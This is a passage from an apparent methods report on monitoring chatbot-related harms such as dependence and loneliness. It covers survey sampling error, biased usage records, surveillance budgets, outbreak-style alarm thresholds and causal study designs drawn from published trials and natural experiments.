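The planners face a similar choice between a small random panel and a huge set of usage records. Suppose that 5.85% of weekly users would screen positive for dependence, as in the earlier example, and that the panel has 2,000 of these users. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

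√(0.0585 × 0.9415 / 2,000) = 0.0052, or about 0.5 points

The panel's result will therefore usually fall between about 4.8% and 6.9%.

Suppose a company supplies records of a million users, but its heaviest users are more likely to be in the data, so the records overstate the rate by 3 points. The estimate will be close to 8.85% when the true rate is 5.85%. The standard error is only about 0.03 points, but the total error is still about 3 points. A random sample of about 61 people would be as accurate. Ten million records would reduce the standard error further but leave the bias unchanged.

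Random selection removes only this kind of bias, not the questionnaire's false positives, which still make up most of the panel's 5.85%.

For a trend, the biased records may be better than the panel. If true dependence doubles from 1% to 2%, the share who screen positive rises from 5.85% to 6.70%. What the records show depends on what happens to their bias:

| | First quarter | Later quarter | Apparent change |
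|---|---|---|---|
| True screening rate | 5.85% | 6.70% | +0.85 |
| Records, bias stays at 3 points | 8.85% | 9.70% | +0.85 |
| Records, bias grows to 4 points | 8.85% | 10.70% | +1.85 |
| Records, bias shrinks to 2 points | 8.85% | 8.70% | −0.15 |

The panel would probably miss the rise, because the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the bias in the records is constant, it cancels out and the records show the rise almost exactly. But if the bias shrinks by one point, they show a slight fall even though dependence has doubled.

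A survey's bias can change even when some groups remain just as overrepresented among those who answer. Suppose vaccinated people are always twice as likely as others to answer a survey. When 10% of the population is vaccinated, the survey shows 18%, and when 50% is vaccinated, it shows 67%, so the error doubles from about 8 percentage points to 17. Bradley and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened in 2021.

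Uneven response rates distort estimates of relative change less when the condition is rare. If dependent users are twice as likely to answer as other users, the survey shows about twice the true rate whether that rate is 1% or 1.5%, so it still gets the relative change roughly right. Planners should therefore treat a relative change as more reliable than a level, as long as they have reason to believe that the same sorts of people keep answering.

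### Three ways to spend two million dollars

Published costs are scarce and hard to compare. Surveillance at each Indonesian hospital cost $40,000 a year, of which Susilarini and colleagues attributed $5,900 to training. Puerto Rico's system costs about $700,000 a year for several sites, including staff and laboratory supplies. In Kentucky in 1983, officials spent $4,299 on staff and telephone calls to ask doctors about hepatitis A, and found nine cases they would otherwise have missed, or about $480 per case. None of these systems surveyed chatbot users, and there seems to be no published cost for a panel like the planners'.

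The planners therefore have to guess, and all of the following costs are assumptions:

- Central staff and the open reporting service cost $400,000 a year, which leaves $1.6 million.
- A cheap site, where a receptionist hands out questionnaires, costs $20,000 a year, half the Indonesian figure.
- A good site, with trained interviewers and regular supervision, costs $80,000, twice the Indonesian figure.
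- A completed panel questionnaire costs $70, including the cost of finding a weekly user.
- An interview with a clinician costs $500.
- Access to one company's records, with analysts and outside checks on its classifier, costs $900,000 a year.
- Recruiting a user who answers the questionnaire and also shares their records costs $100 a quarter.

The money would pay for 80 cheap sites at clinics, colleges and workplaces. If each site surveyed 50 users, the quarterly sample would be 4,000. The standard error would be about 0.45 points after allowing for the similarity of people at the same site, slightly better than the panel's. But the sites would miss anyone who never visits them, and nobody would check which positive screens were real.

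The sites could report every week, but an estimate from a week's 300 or so answers would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so planners would need to wait most of a quarter for a useful figure. They might also do better with fewer sites. In Iowa, 17 well-placed sites found as many flu cases as 19 volunteer sites. China's 556 sentinel hospitals each test 5 to 15 patients a week, and Cheng, Collender and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Towards a simulation framework for optimizing infectious disease surveillance* that testing more patients at fewer hospitals might detect outbreaks sooner for the same money, though they didn't test the idea on China's network.

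One design combines ten good sites with a panel of 2,000 users surveyed every quarter. The sites would cover high-risk groups, such as psychiatric patients, and the panel would cover users in general. The sites would cost $800,000 and the panel $560,000. Clinical interviews with the roughly 117 panel members who screen positive each quarter would cost another $234,000.

The interviews are worth their cost because they let clinicians remove the false positives. A doubling of dependence from 1% to 2% then appears as a 1-point change with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it would probably be detectable. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would still be hard to detect between two quarters.

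This option is slow. If each round takes six weeks to complete and analyse, planners might not learn of a change that begins just after one round until four and a half months later. They could split the same 8,000 questionnaires a year into monthly rounds of 667, but the standard error of each round would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 points. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a choice between catching quick changes and reducing statistical uncertainty.

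To combine usage data with a validation sample, the planners would buy access to one company's records and spend $400,000 on 1,000 users a quarter who agree to share their records and answer the questionnaire. Another $300,000 would pay for 150 clinical interviews a quarter, enough for everyone flagged by either the records or the questionnaire. The records could reveal a sudden change within about a week, and the validation sample would show whether their accuracy was drifting.

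The sample would correct the rate less accurately than planners might hope. Suppose the records flag 8.85% of users and the questionnaire flags 5.85%. Planners can subtract the average difference they find in the sample, but that estimate has its own sampling error. If the two sources classify 4% of users differently, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If they classify 9% differently, the standard error is about 0.9 points, which is worse than the 0.7 planners would get from the 1,000 questionnaires alone. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from other users.

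| | Many cheap sites | Good sites plus panel | Usage data plus validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weekly reports, but a quarter for a precise figure | Up to four and a half months | About a week, with a check every quarter |
| Coverage | People who visit the 80 sites | All weekly users, except those who refuse or drop out | One company's users |
| Standard error of the screening rate | 0.45 points | 0.5 points | 0.03 points before correction, 0.6 to 0.9 after |
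| Likely bias | Unknown, and may change with the visitors | Smallest, if most people respond | Possibly large, and may change with each update |
| Best purpose | Finding leads on new harms | Following trends and estimating total burden | Seeing the effect of a product change quickly |

The second option suits the planners best because they mainly want to track the trend in dependence. If a company later offered its records free, the planners could add them as a fast but less trustworthy indicator and check them against the panel. European flu surveillance already combines sources in this way. ECDC describes countries that could count flu-like illness from nearly all doctors' electronic records while a smaller sentinel network takes the swabs.

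The choice depends heavily on the assumed prices. If a panel questionnaire cost $140 instead of $70, the panel would cost $1.12 million and leave enough for only three good sites. The planners should learn the real price during their trial year, before they recruit sites they may have to drop. German and colleagues warn that restarting a surveillance system can cost far more than keeping it going, and any gap would also interrupt the trend data.

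## Setting baselines and alarm thresholds

Once data arrive regularly, planners need a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Every count rises and falls by chance, and staff who investigate every rise will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Flu agencies compare each week's figure with a baseline, the normal level and variation of an indicator, and set a threshold above it. A figure above the threshold is a signal, which calls for an investigation but doesn't show what caused the change.

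### How flu systems use past seasons

CDC calculates its baseline from weeks with little flu, meaning runs of two or more weeks that each account for less than 2% of the season's positive flu tests. It averages the share of visits that were for flu-like illness in those weeks over three seasons, then adds two standard deviations. For 2025–26 this gave a national baseline of 3.1%. The US share passed that level in the week ending 6 December, reaching 3.2%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu admissions hit 3rd-highest early season level in 15 years*. Regional baselines ranged from 2.0% to 4.5%, so CDC advises against applying the national figure to a region.

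CDC also sets a threshold for week-to-week changes in the share of flu tests that are positive. In quiet periods, this share changes by an average of 0.16 percentage points a week, and two standard deviations equal 0.37 points. CDC ignores changes smaller than their sum, about 0.5 points. By this threshold, the share rose in seven of ten US regions and fell in three in the week ending 21 November 2026, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026).

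WHO uses one threshold to mark the start of a flu season and a separate "alert threshold" to identify an unusually bad one. To set the alert threshold, analysts line up past seasons by their peaks, because averaging by calendar week would merge early and late seasons into one low, wide curve. They then calculate the mean and standard deviation for each week and draw a line 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. WHO says one season in 20 should exceed this line, but that rate applies to each individual week. A flu season lasts about 33 weeks, so more than one season in 20 will cross the line at some point.

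Many European countries use the Moving Epidemic Method to set flu epidemic thresholds. Ontas (2026), in *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*, applied it to ten seasons of flu tests, after excluding two pandemic seasons when laboratories had largely switched to testing for COVID-19. The method first finds the run of weeks that contains most of a season's flu. It then takes three values from before that run in each season, 30 in all, and sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above their mean. The threshold for Türkiye was 10.59% of tests positive. When Ontas tested the method on each season using a threshold calculated from the others, it detected 77% of epidemic weeks and correctly classified 88% of the other weeks as non-epidemic.

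### Three detection rules

The simplest rule compares each new count with the last few. CDC developed one version for data with little history, and Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, give its formula:

alarm if count > mean of the last 7 counts + 3 × their standard deviation

If the mean and standard deviation were known exactly, this rule would trigger by chance in 0.13% of weeks. But seven counts give only a rough estimate of both, and Allévius and Höhle calculate that the real rate is 1.55%, more than ten times as high.

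The second rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

new sum = old sum + (count − baseline mean) / standard deviation − k

If the sum is negative, the analyst resets it to zero. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h, often 4 or 5.

The third rule, the Farrington algorithm, is popular with European public health institutes. It fits a regression to counts from the same time of year in earlier years:

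log(expected count) = a + b × time

The threshold allows for both the variation in counts and the uncertainty of the prediction:

threshold = expected count + z × √(φ × expected count + variance of the prediction)

Here φ measures how much more the counts vary than they would from chance alone, and z sets the false-alarm rate. If the expected count is 100, φ is 2 and the prediction has a standard error of 5, a 1% false-alarm rate (z = 2.33) gives a threshold of 100 + 2.33 × √(200 + 25), or about 135.

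*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes further safeguards in the algorithm, which gives past outbreaks less weight and includes a trend only if there are more than three years of data. An improved version leaves out the latest 26 weeks so that an outbreak already under way doesn't raise its own threshold. According to *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection* (2019), Germany's Robert Koch Institute uses this version, but it still produces many false alarms that epidemiologists have to check.

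### A slow rise over 12 weeks

Suppose helplines in the invented country record how many callers mention a chatbot each week. In the first seven weeks, the counts are 96, 109, 92, 107, 87, 114 and 95, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The counts then start to climb. The table shows the results of the first two rules, with k = 0.5 and h = 4 for the CUSUM.

| Week | Count | Moving threshold | CUSUM |
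|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 109 | 130 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 114 | 133 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 118 | 136 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 121 | 140 | **4.2 (alarm)** |
| 12 | 127 | 146 | 6.4 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 11, but the moving rule raises none. As the higher counts enter the moving baseline, they increase both its mean and standard deviation, so the threshold rises almost as fast as the number of calls. The CUSUM compares each week's count with the original baseline of 100 and adds any excess to a running total.

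The CUSUM is worse at detecting a brief spike. If the count had jumped to 140 in week 8 and then returned to normal, the moving rule would have raised an alarm at once, but the CUSUM would have reached only 3.5. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, a test of six rules on hospital data, the CUSUM detected five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while the other rules detected all seven.

A CUSUM also needs a reliable baseline. If the assumed mean of 100 is correct, this one would give a false alarm about once every 340 weeks. If the true mean were 104, which seven weeks of data couldn't rule out, it would give one about every 40 weeks. WHO warns that such methods may react to small changes in how well sites report.

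The planners should therefore use a fast rule and a slow one together. English health officials similarly compare each day's emergency department data with both the previous two weeks and the previous two years (*Retrospective observational study of emergency department syndromic surveillance data*). The planners could not use the Farrington rule yet, because the helplines have only 12 weeks of data.

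### Sixty-two false alarms a year

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms in a large network. If 40 sites each report three indicators every week, analysts run 40 × 3 × 52 = 6,240 tests a year. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they can expect about 62 false alarms a year, and about 70% of weeks will have at least one. If there are five real changes a year and the alarm rule detects four, only about 6% of alarms will be real.

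Existing health surveillance systems raise false alarms even when their false-alarm rates are low. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that monitors deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at 135 English hospital trusts. The annual chance of a false alarm was only 0.1% for each group at each trust, but this meant up to 17 false alarms a year across the system. Chance alone may have caused 19% of the alerts over three years. In *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System*, a study of Peruvian naval sites, the detection rules raised no alarm in 97.4% of the weeks without an outbreak at one site. Yet only 20% of the alarms there were real, because the site had just one outbreak in three years.

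Another system monitored 911 calls for signs of contaminated water. It raised 85 alarms in 17 months, all of them false. Many involved too few cases to interest health officials, and the operators added another filter (*Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination*).

The planners could reduce the burden in three ways:

| Method | False alarms a year | Added delay | What it may miss |
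|---|---|---|---|
| Test each site separately | About 62 | None | – |
| Pool all 40 sites | About 1.6 | Until enough sites have reported | A rise at one site |
| Require a second week | About 0.6 | One week | A rise that lasts one week |
| Rank signals and investigate one every two weeks | At most 26 | Up to two weeks for the top signal, longer for others | A real signal far down the list |

Pooling counts across sites works best for detecting a small rise that occurs everywhere. Suppose each of 40 sites averages 10 reports a week and the counts vary only by chance. A 15% rise at every site is half a standard deviation at each, but three standard deviations in the pooled count of 400. But if reports triple at one site, the rise is six standard deviations there and only one in the pooled count. Analysts can test at several levels to detect both kinds of rise. Allévius and Höhle describe how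 analysts studying rabies in foxes in the German state of Hesse tested 26 districts, three larger areas and the whole state, and identified the districts where an outbreak began.

The figure of 0.6 for a second confirming week holds only if false alarms in successive weeks are unrelated, but a new receptionist who counts patients differently could trigger alarms for weeks. Confirmation also works badly with a moving baseline. If helpline calls jumped to 140 in week 8, that count would push the threshold for week 9 to about 160, so a second week at 140 wouldn't confirm the first. Salmon and colleagues show the same effect in German salmonella data, where the threshold after a 2011 outbreak was so high that a smaller outbreak would have gone undetected. The planners should keep the latest few weeks out of the baseline.

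Ranking the signals limits reviewers' work but doesn't make any signal more likely to be real. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, built a ranked list for a US research group that monitors up to five million data points a day. Reviewers start with the most unusual figures and stop when they run out of time or interest. They recorded events 54 times faster than with the group's earlier system. Reviewers had already given up on thousands of daily alerts, so that earlier system was mostly manual, and the comparison probably overstates how much ranking improves on a well-tuned alarm. For a network with 120 weekly figures, a spreadsheet sorted by each figure's departure from its baseline would be enough.

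Holidays can cause signals even when every site reports correctly. In CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet*, flu-like illness rose from 2.5% to 3.1% of visits in Thanksgiving week 2025, before weighting by state. Visits for flu-like illness rose by only 6%, while total visits fell by 14%. If total visits had stayed level, the share would have been about 2.7%.

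### How many people a survey needs

For the quarterly dependence survey, the main danger is missing a real change. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% and accept a 5% chance of declaring a rise or fall when nothing has changed. The number of people needed in each round is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

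Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who test positive in the two rounds, 1.96 sets the 5% error rate, and 0.84 sets the 80% power.

With a perfect test, detecting a doubling of dependence from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per round:

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The planners' questionnaire is imperfect, and the same doubling moves the share of positive screens only from 5.85% to 6.70%:

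7.84 × (0.0551 + 0.0625) / 0.0085² ≈ 12,800

To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the planners would need about 7,700 people with a perfect test and 49,000 with the questionnaire, because the change measured by the questionnaire is smaller and false positives add noise.

The planned panel of 2,000 would have about a 20% chance of detecting the doubling from the questionnaire alone. If clinicians interviewed everyone who screened positive and made no mistakes, the chance would rise to about 70%. Reaching 80% with those interviews would take a panel of about 2,600.

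These calculations assume that each round surveys different people. Surveying the same people again reduces the required sample size if their answers tend to persist. If the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds is 0.5, the required sample size roughly halves. The planners can estimate this correlation during the trial year. They will lose some of the benefit as they replace panel members.

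### Baselines for a technology with no past

The flu methods need years of consistent data. *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, which compared thresholds across countries, included only countries with at least six consecutive seasons of data and no major change in their surveillance systems. Planners have no such record for chatbots, and harm from chatbots has no off-season when it mostly disappears, as flu does.

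Planners can partly make up for missing history by using data from other sources. The CDC gives a clinic with too little history the baseline of similar practices, so planners could give a new school the average of the other schools. For loneliness or sleep, they could look for surveys from before chatbots became popular. But dependence on chatbots was zero before chatbots existed, and the first year's level is only a reference point. If 1% of users are dependent that year, calling 1% "normal" would mean accepting the harm that has already occurred.

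The planners therefore need an action level as well as an alarm for change. For instance, the health ministry could agree in advance to expand treatment if estimated prevalence reaches 1.5%. If true prevalence stayed at 1%, the estimate from the panel with clinical interviews would reach 1.5% by chance in about 3% of rounds.

Alarm rules that adapt to recent data can miss steady growth. Suppose the prevalence of dependence starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every quarter. A regression with a trend will include this rise in its baseline, so prevalence could double in ten quarters without an alarm. The planners should keep comparing new figures with the first year, and use the trend only to detect growth that speeds up. They should also monitor rates instead of counts where they can, because the number of users keeps growing.

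A model update can change many people's experience on the same day. OpenAI began to withdraw the flawed GPT-4o update within days, so a rule that waited for a second week of data to confirm a change would have raised its alarm too late. After each major update, the planners could check daily data from test accounts and company records with a fast rule that doesn't require a confirming week. If they checked three pooled indicators once after each of 20 updates a year, a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce less than one false alarm a year on average. Checking all 120 separate series would produce about 24.

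### When the measuring instrument changes

A larger sample doesn't correct for a change in what is being counted. CDC's national baseline for flu-like illness was 2.2% in 2018, according to its *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, and 3.1% by the same formula in 2025–26. Between those dates, CDC stopped excluding patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. The new definition may explain only part of the rise, since COVID-19 also causes fever and coughs. Even so, a reading of 2.5% would have been above the baseline in 2018 and below it in 2025–26.

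An AI company's classifier is especially likely to drift because the company may update it at the same time as the chatbot it monitors. The chatbot's behavior and the classifier's accuracy then change together.

The first remedy is for the planners to keep the questionnaire's wording fixed and ask companies to keep an old version of the classifier running. But an unchanged classifier can become less accurate as chatbots and their users change how they write. Suppose it flags 0.15% of users two years in a row, but catches 60% of attached users in the first year and only 45% in the second. Ignoring false positives, the true share of attached users has risen from 0.25% to 0.33% while the published figure has stayed the same.

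When a classifier has to change, analysts can run both versions on the same week's conversations to get a conversion factor. If the old classifier flags 0.15% of users and the new one flags 0.20%, analysts can multiply new figures by 0.75 to compare them with old ones. A later reading of 0.22% then becomes 0.165%, which is 10% above the old 0.15%. Without the conversion, the rise would appear to be 47%. The overlap should last several weeks, because the ratio may vary with what people talk about. Salmon and colleagues suggest a similar overlap when the detection rule changes, with the old model supplying the alarms while the new one stabilizes.

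It would be better to ask everyone both versions of the questionnaire, in random order, than to give each version to half the panel. Splitting the panel wouldn't work because, with 1,000 people in each half, the difference would have a standard error of about one percentage point, which is larger than the change a doubling of dependence would produce.

The third remedy is to re-score stored samples. With users' consent, companies could add recent conversations each quarter to the fixed set that clinicians have rated, and run every new classifier on the whole collection. Clinicians' ratings of the additions would show whether the classifier's accuracy had changed. OpenAI's classifier would flag only about 15 users for attachment in a random sample of 10,000, so the collection should include extra flagged users, and analysts should weight the results to match flagged users' share of all users.

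Clinicians' standards can drift too. The planners could record some of the first year's interviews and mix them, undated, with later recordings for clinicians to rate. If clinicians confirmed 18 cases in the first-year recordings originally and 22 when they rated them again, part of any apparent rise in dependence would come from clinicians' looser standards.

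## Finding out whether AI caused a change

Suppose that the panel's estimate of dependence, after clinical interviews, rises from 1% to 2% in a year, or from 20 confirmed cases among 2,000 users to 40. The planners now have a signal but no explanation. Investigators of disease outbreaks usually work through a series of steps before they name a cause, and the planners could adapt them:

1. Check the data. Analysts look for a reworded question, a new interviewer or a different mix of panel members.
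2. Confirm the cases. The undated interview recordings show whether clinicians have become readier to diagnose dependence.
3. Describe who is affected, by age, product, purpose of use and the date when the trouble began.
4. Compare people who had the suspected exposure with people who didn't.
5. Test each remaining explanation by looking for facts that would contradict it.

The fourth step needs care, because nobody can become dependent on a chatbot without using one. Planners have to compare users of different products, or study a harm that non-users can also suffer, such as depression.

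Suppose 200 panel members use the same companion app. In the first year, five of them (2.5%) were dependent, as were 15 of the other 1,800 members (0.8%). Now 25 of the app's users (12.5%) are dependent, while the number among the other members is still 15.

This narrows the search to the app but doesn't prove that the app is at fault. Its maker may have added a feature that encourages long conversations, or an advertising campaign may have attracted isolated people who would have become dependent on any companion. The planners can test the advertising explanation by looking only at people who used the app in both years. If they got worse too, advertising can't fully explain the change.

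### Loneliness as cause and effect

Suppose a companion app has no effect on loneliness, but 30% of lonely adults use it, compared with 10% of other adults. If 10% of adults are lonely, then 12 out of 100 adults use the app, and three of those 12 (25%) are lonely. Of the 88 who don't use it, seven (8%) are lonely. The app's users are about three times as likely to be lonely. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect, loneliness, is really the cause.

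A cohort study, which follows the same people over time, can show whether AI use or the change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Folk and Dunn surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Those who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who increased this use felt more isolated four months later.

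That result comes from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Their findings support reverse causation more consistently than harm, though both could be true.

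*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those most engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company.

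But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use and well-being. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappy first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the recruitment website, and heavy users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this dropout, but not for reasons they hadn't measured.

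Researchers can also compare new users with similar people who don't use the product. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", referring to a companion chatbot. They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with Reddit users who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, voice assistants, or neither. The last group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned each person an invented one.

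After people began posting about Replika, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. They also wrote more about their relationships. Yet matching people on a year of posts can't account for a breakup just before someone began posting about Replika. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people interviewed for the study often turned to AI companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Joining a forum about companionship may also lead people to write about loneliness they already felt.

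### A proposed study of depression in teenagers

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* outlines a cohort study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Its main elements are:

- The participants are aged 13 to 17 and have no earlier diagnosis of depression.
- The exposure is chatbot use over 12 months, measured by the teenagers' own reports and by logs from their devices.
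- The outcome is a new depressive episode, meaning a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents.
- The confounders, which could affect both chatbot use and depression, include earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and relationships with peers.

Excluding teenagers who already have a diagnosis reduces reverse causation but doesn't remove it, since a teenager's mood may sink for months before anyone diagnoses depression. Mood and chatbot use can also affect each other over time. If a girl's chatbot use in February lowers her mood in March, and she then chats more in April, her March mood is both an effect of earlier use and a cause of later use. Simply adjusting for March mood would hide part of the harm the researchers want to measure.

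One solution is to weight people by how unusual their chatbot use is, given their mood and history. Suppose 80% of sad teenagers use chatbots heavily and 20% lightly. Each heavy user in this group gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each light user gets 1/0.2, or 5. After weighting, heavy and light use are equally common among sad teenagers. If researchers do the same for cheerful teenagers, sadness no longer predicts use. But the method can't correct for a cause that nobody recorded, such as bullying.

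The paper also mentions that it is hard to separate the effects of a chatbot from the effects of giving up other activities for it. If a boy chats until 2 a.m. and becomes depressed from lack of sleep, the chatbot has contributed to his depression. Researchers who want to measure the chatbot's total effect should therefore not adjust for the lost sleep.

The study would have to be large. If 5% of light users and 6% of heavy users became depressed within a year, researchers would need about 8,100 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with no confounding. The planners couldn't afford this on $2 million a year, but they could add the exposure questions to a health survey that already follows teenagers.

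### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so lonely people can't choose their own group. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

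The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They talked about a personal topic, a non-personal topic or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

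After the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who used text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose freely. However, adjusting for time spent weakens the benefit of randomization because the voices led people to chat longer. A text user and a voice user who both chatted for six minutes a day may therefore be different sorts of people.

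The most worrying result was that people who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to chat rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so loneliness may have caused the extra use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the season.

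### Trials with other comparisons

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute altered the internal workings of an open-weight model to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

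People who used the warmer versions reported about six points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in the future. These effects peaked with a moderately warm version, so more warmth did not always mean more attachment. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimated that roughly 25% of people who used a warm version would develop it, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one, or one additional person for every 23. This pattern is much broader than the planners' definition of dependence, because it describes trends in questionnaire answers, and someone who showed it might have no trouble cutting back.

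Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Comparing them with the daily users is a closer test of whether a month of chatbot use is harmful, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Other trials have compared chatbots with other activities. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of this size would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Dunn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to chat with a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Talking to another student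 reduced loneliness most, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

Given these trials, a few minutes of daily use is unlikely to greatly harm the average adult within a month. The trials provide little evidence about dependence as the planners define it, because if 1% of people became dependent, each of the nine groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial would contain about one case. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign isolated teenagers to months of heavy use.

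### Staggered launches

When researchers can't assign exposure, they can sometimes find an event that changed it for reasons unrelated to users' health. If a product reaches one place before another, they can use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change where the product arrived − change where it didn't

Suppose a companion app launches in one region in spring and in another in autumn. Over the summer, the share of people who are lonely rises from 20% to 24% in the first region and from 20% to 22% in the second. The estimated effect is 4 − 2, or 2 percentage points. This assumes that loneliness would otherwise have changed equally in both regions. If the company launched first where loneliness was already rising faster, the estimate would be too high.

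*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method on Change.org, a petition website. Petitioners in the United States, Britain and Canada got an AI writing tool 11 weeks before those in Australia. The tool changed how people worded petitions but not how the petitions fared. The researchers measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. If a quarter of the people in the planners' first region used the companion app, a 2-point effect on the whole region would mean an average effect of 8 points on users, provided the app affected nobody else.

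### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Economists used the ban to study programmers, whose public work on GitHub leaves a dated record. They compared Italian programmers with those in nearby countries where ChatGPT remained available.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) within three weeks of the ban and later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). A separate team, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025).

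| Study | Programmers | Period compared | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 | Two working days before and after | Software releases fell by about 50%, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No overall fall for experienced programmers; less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days |
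| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban and four weeks after | Output fell by 6.4% |

The same ban thus appeared to halve output, leave it mostly unchanged or reduce it slightly. The 50% drop was in software releases, which are rare. On an average day, only about 2.4% of the programmers in that comparison released any. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a time to judge work done in cycles of design, coding and testing, which is a good reason to give their result more weight.

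The ban also didn't cut off all access to AI. Interest in tools for evading internet blocks rose in Italy, and other AI products, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available. Easter fell a week after the ban began, so the holiday could also explain some changes. Using such an event to study health would require frequent surveys already running in several countries, because a quarterly survey could miss a four-week ban.

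Even a perfect ban would show only what happens when people lose a chatbot. Someone who depends on one may feel terrible for a month without it and still be better off a year later. Researchers who saw distress rise during the ban could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had been good for people.

### Outages and model changes

Outages are shorter than bans but more frequent. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) used ChatGPT outages to study 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university. An outage stops students from using ChatGPT whether or not they are diligent, which helps separate the effect of using it from the habits of students who choose to. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's code resembled ChatGPT's answers. They found that relying on ChatGPT for earlier exercises reduced learning over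 the course.

The planners could use outages to estimate how evening chatbot use affects sleep. If evening outages reduced chatbot use by an average of 20 minutes and increased sleep by an average of five minutes, each hour of use would reduce sleep by about 15 minutes. This assumes that outages affect sleep only by stopping people from chatting. The estimate also covers only a single evening, which is too short for a person to become dependent on a chatbot or stop being dependent.

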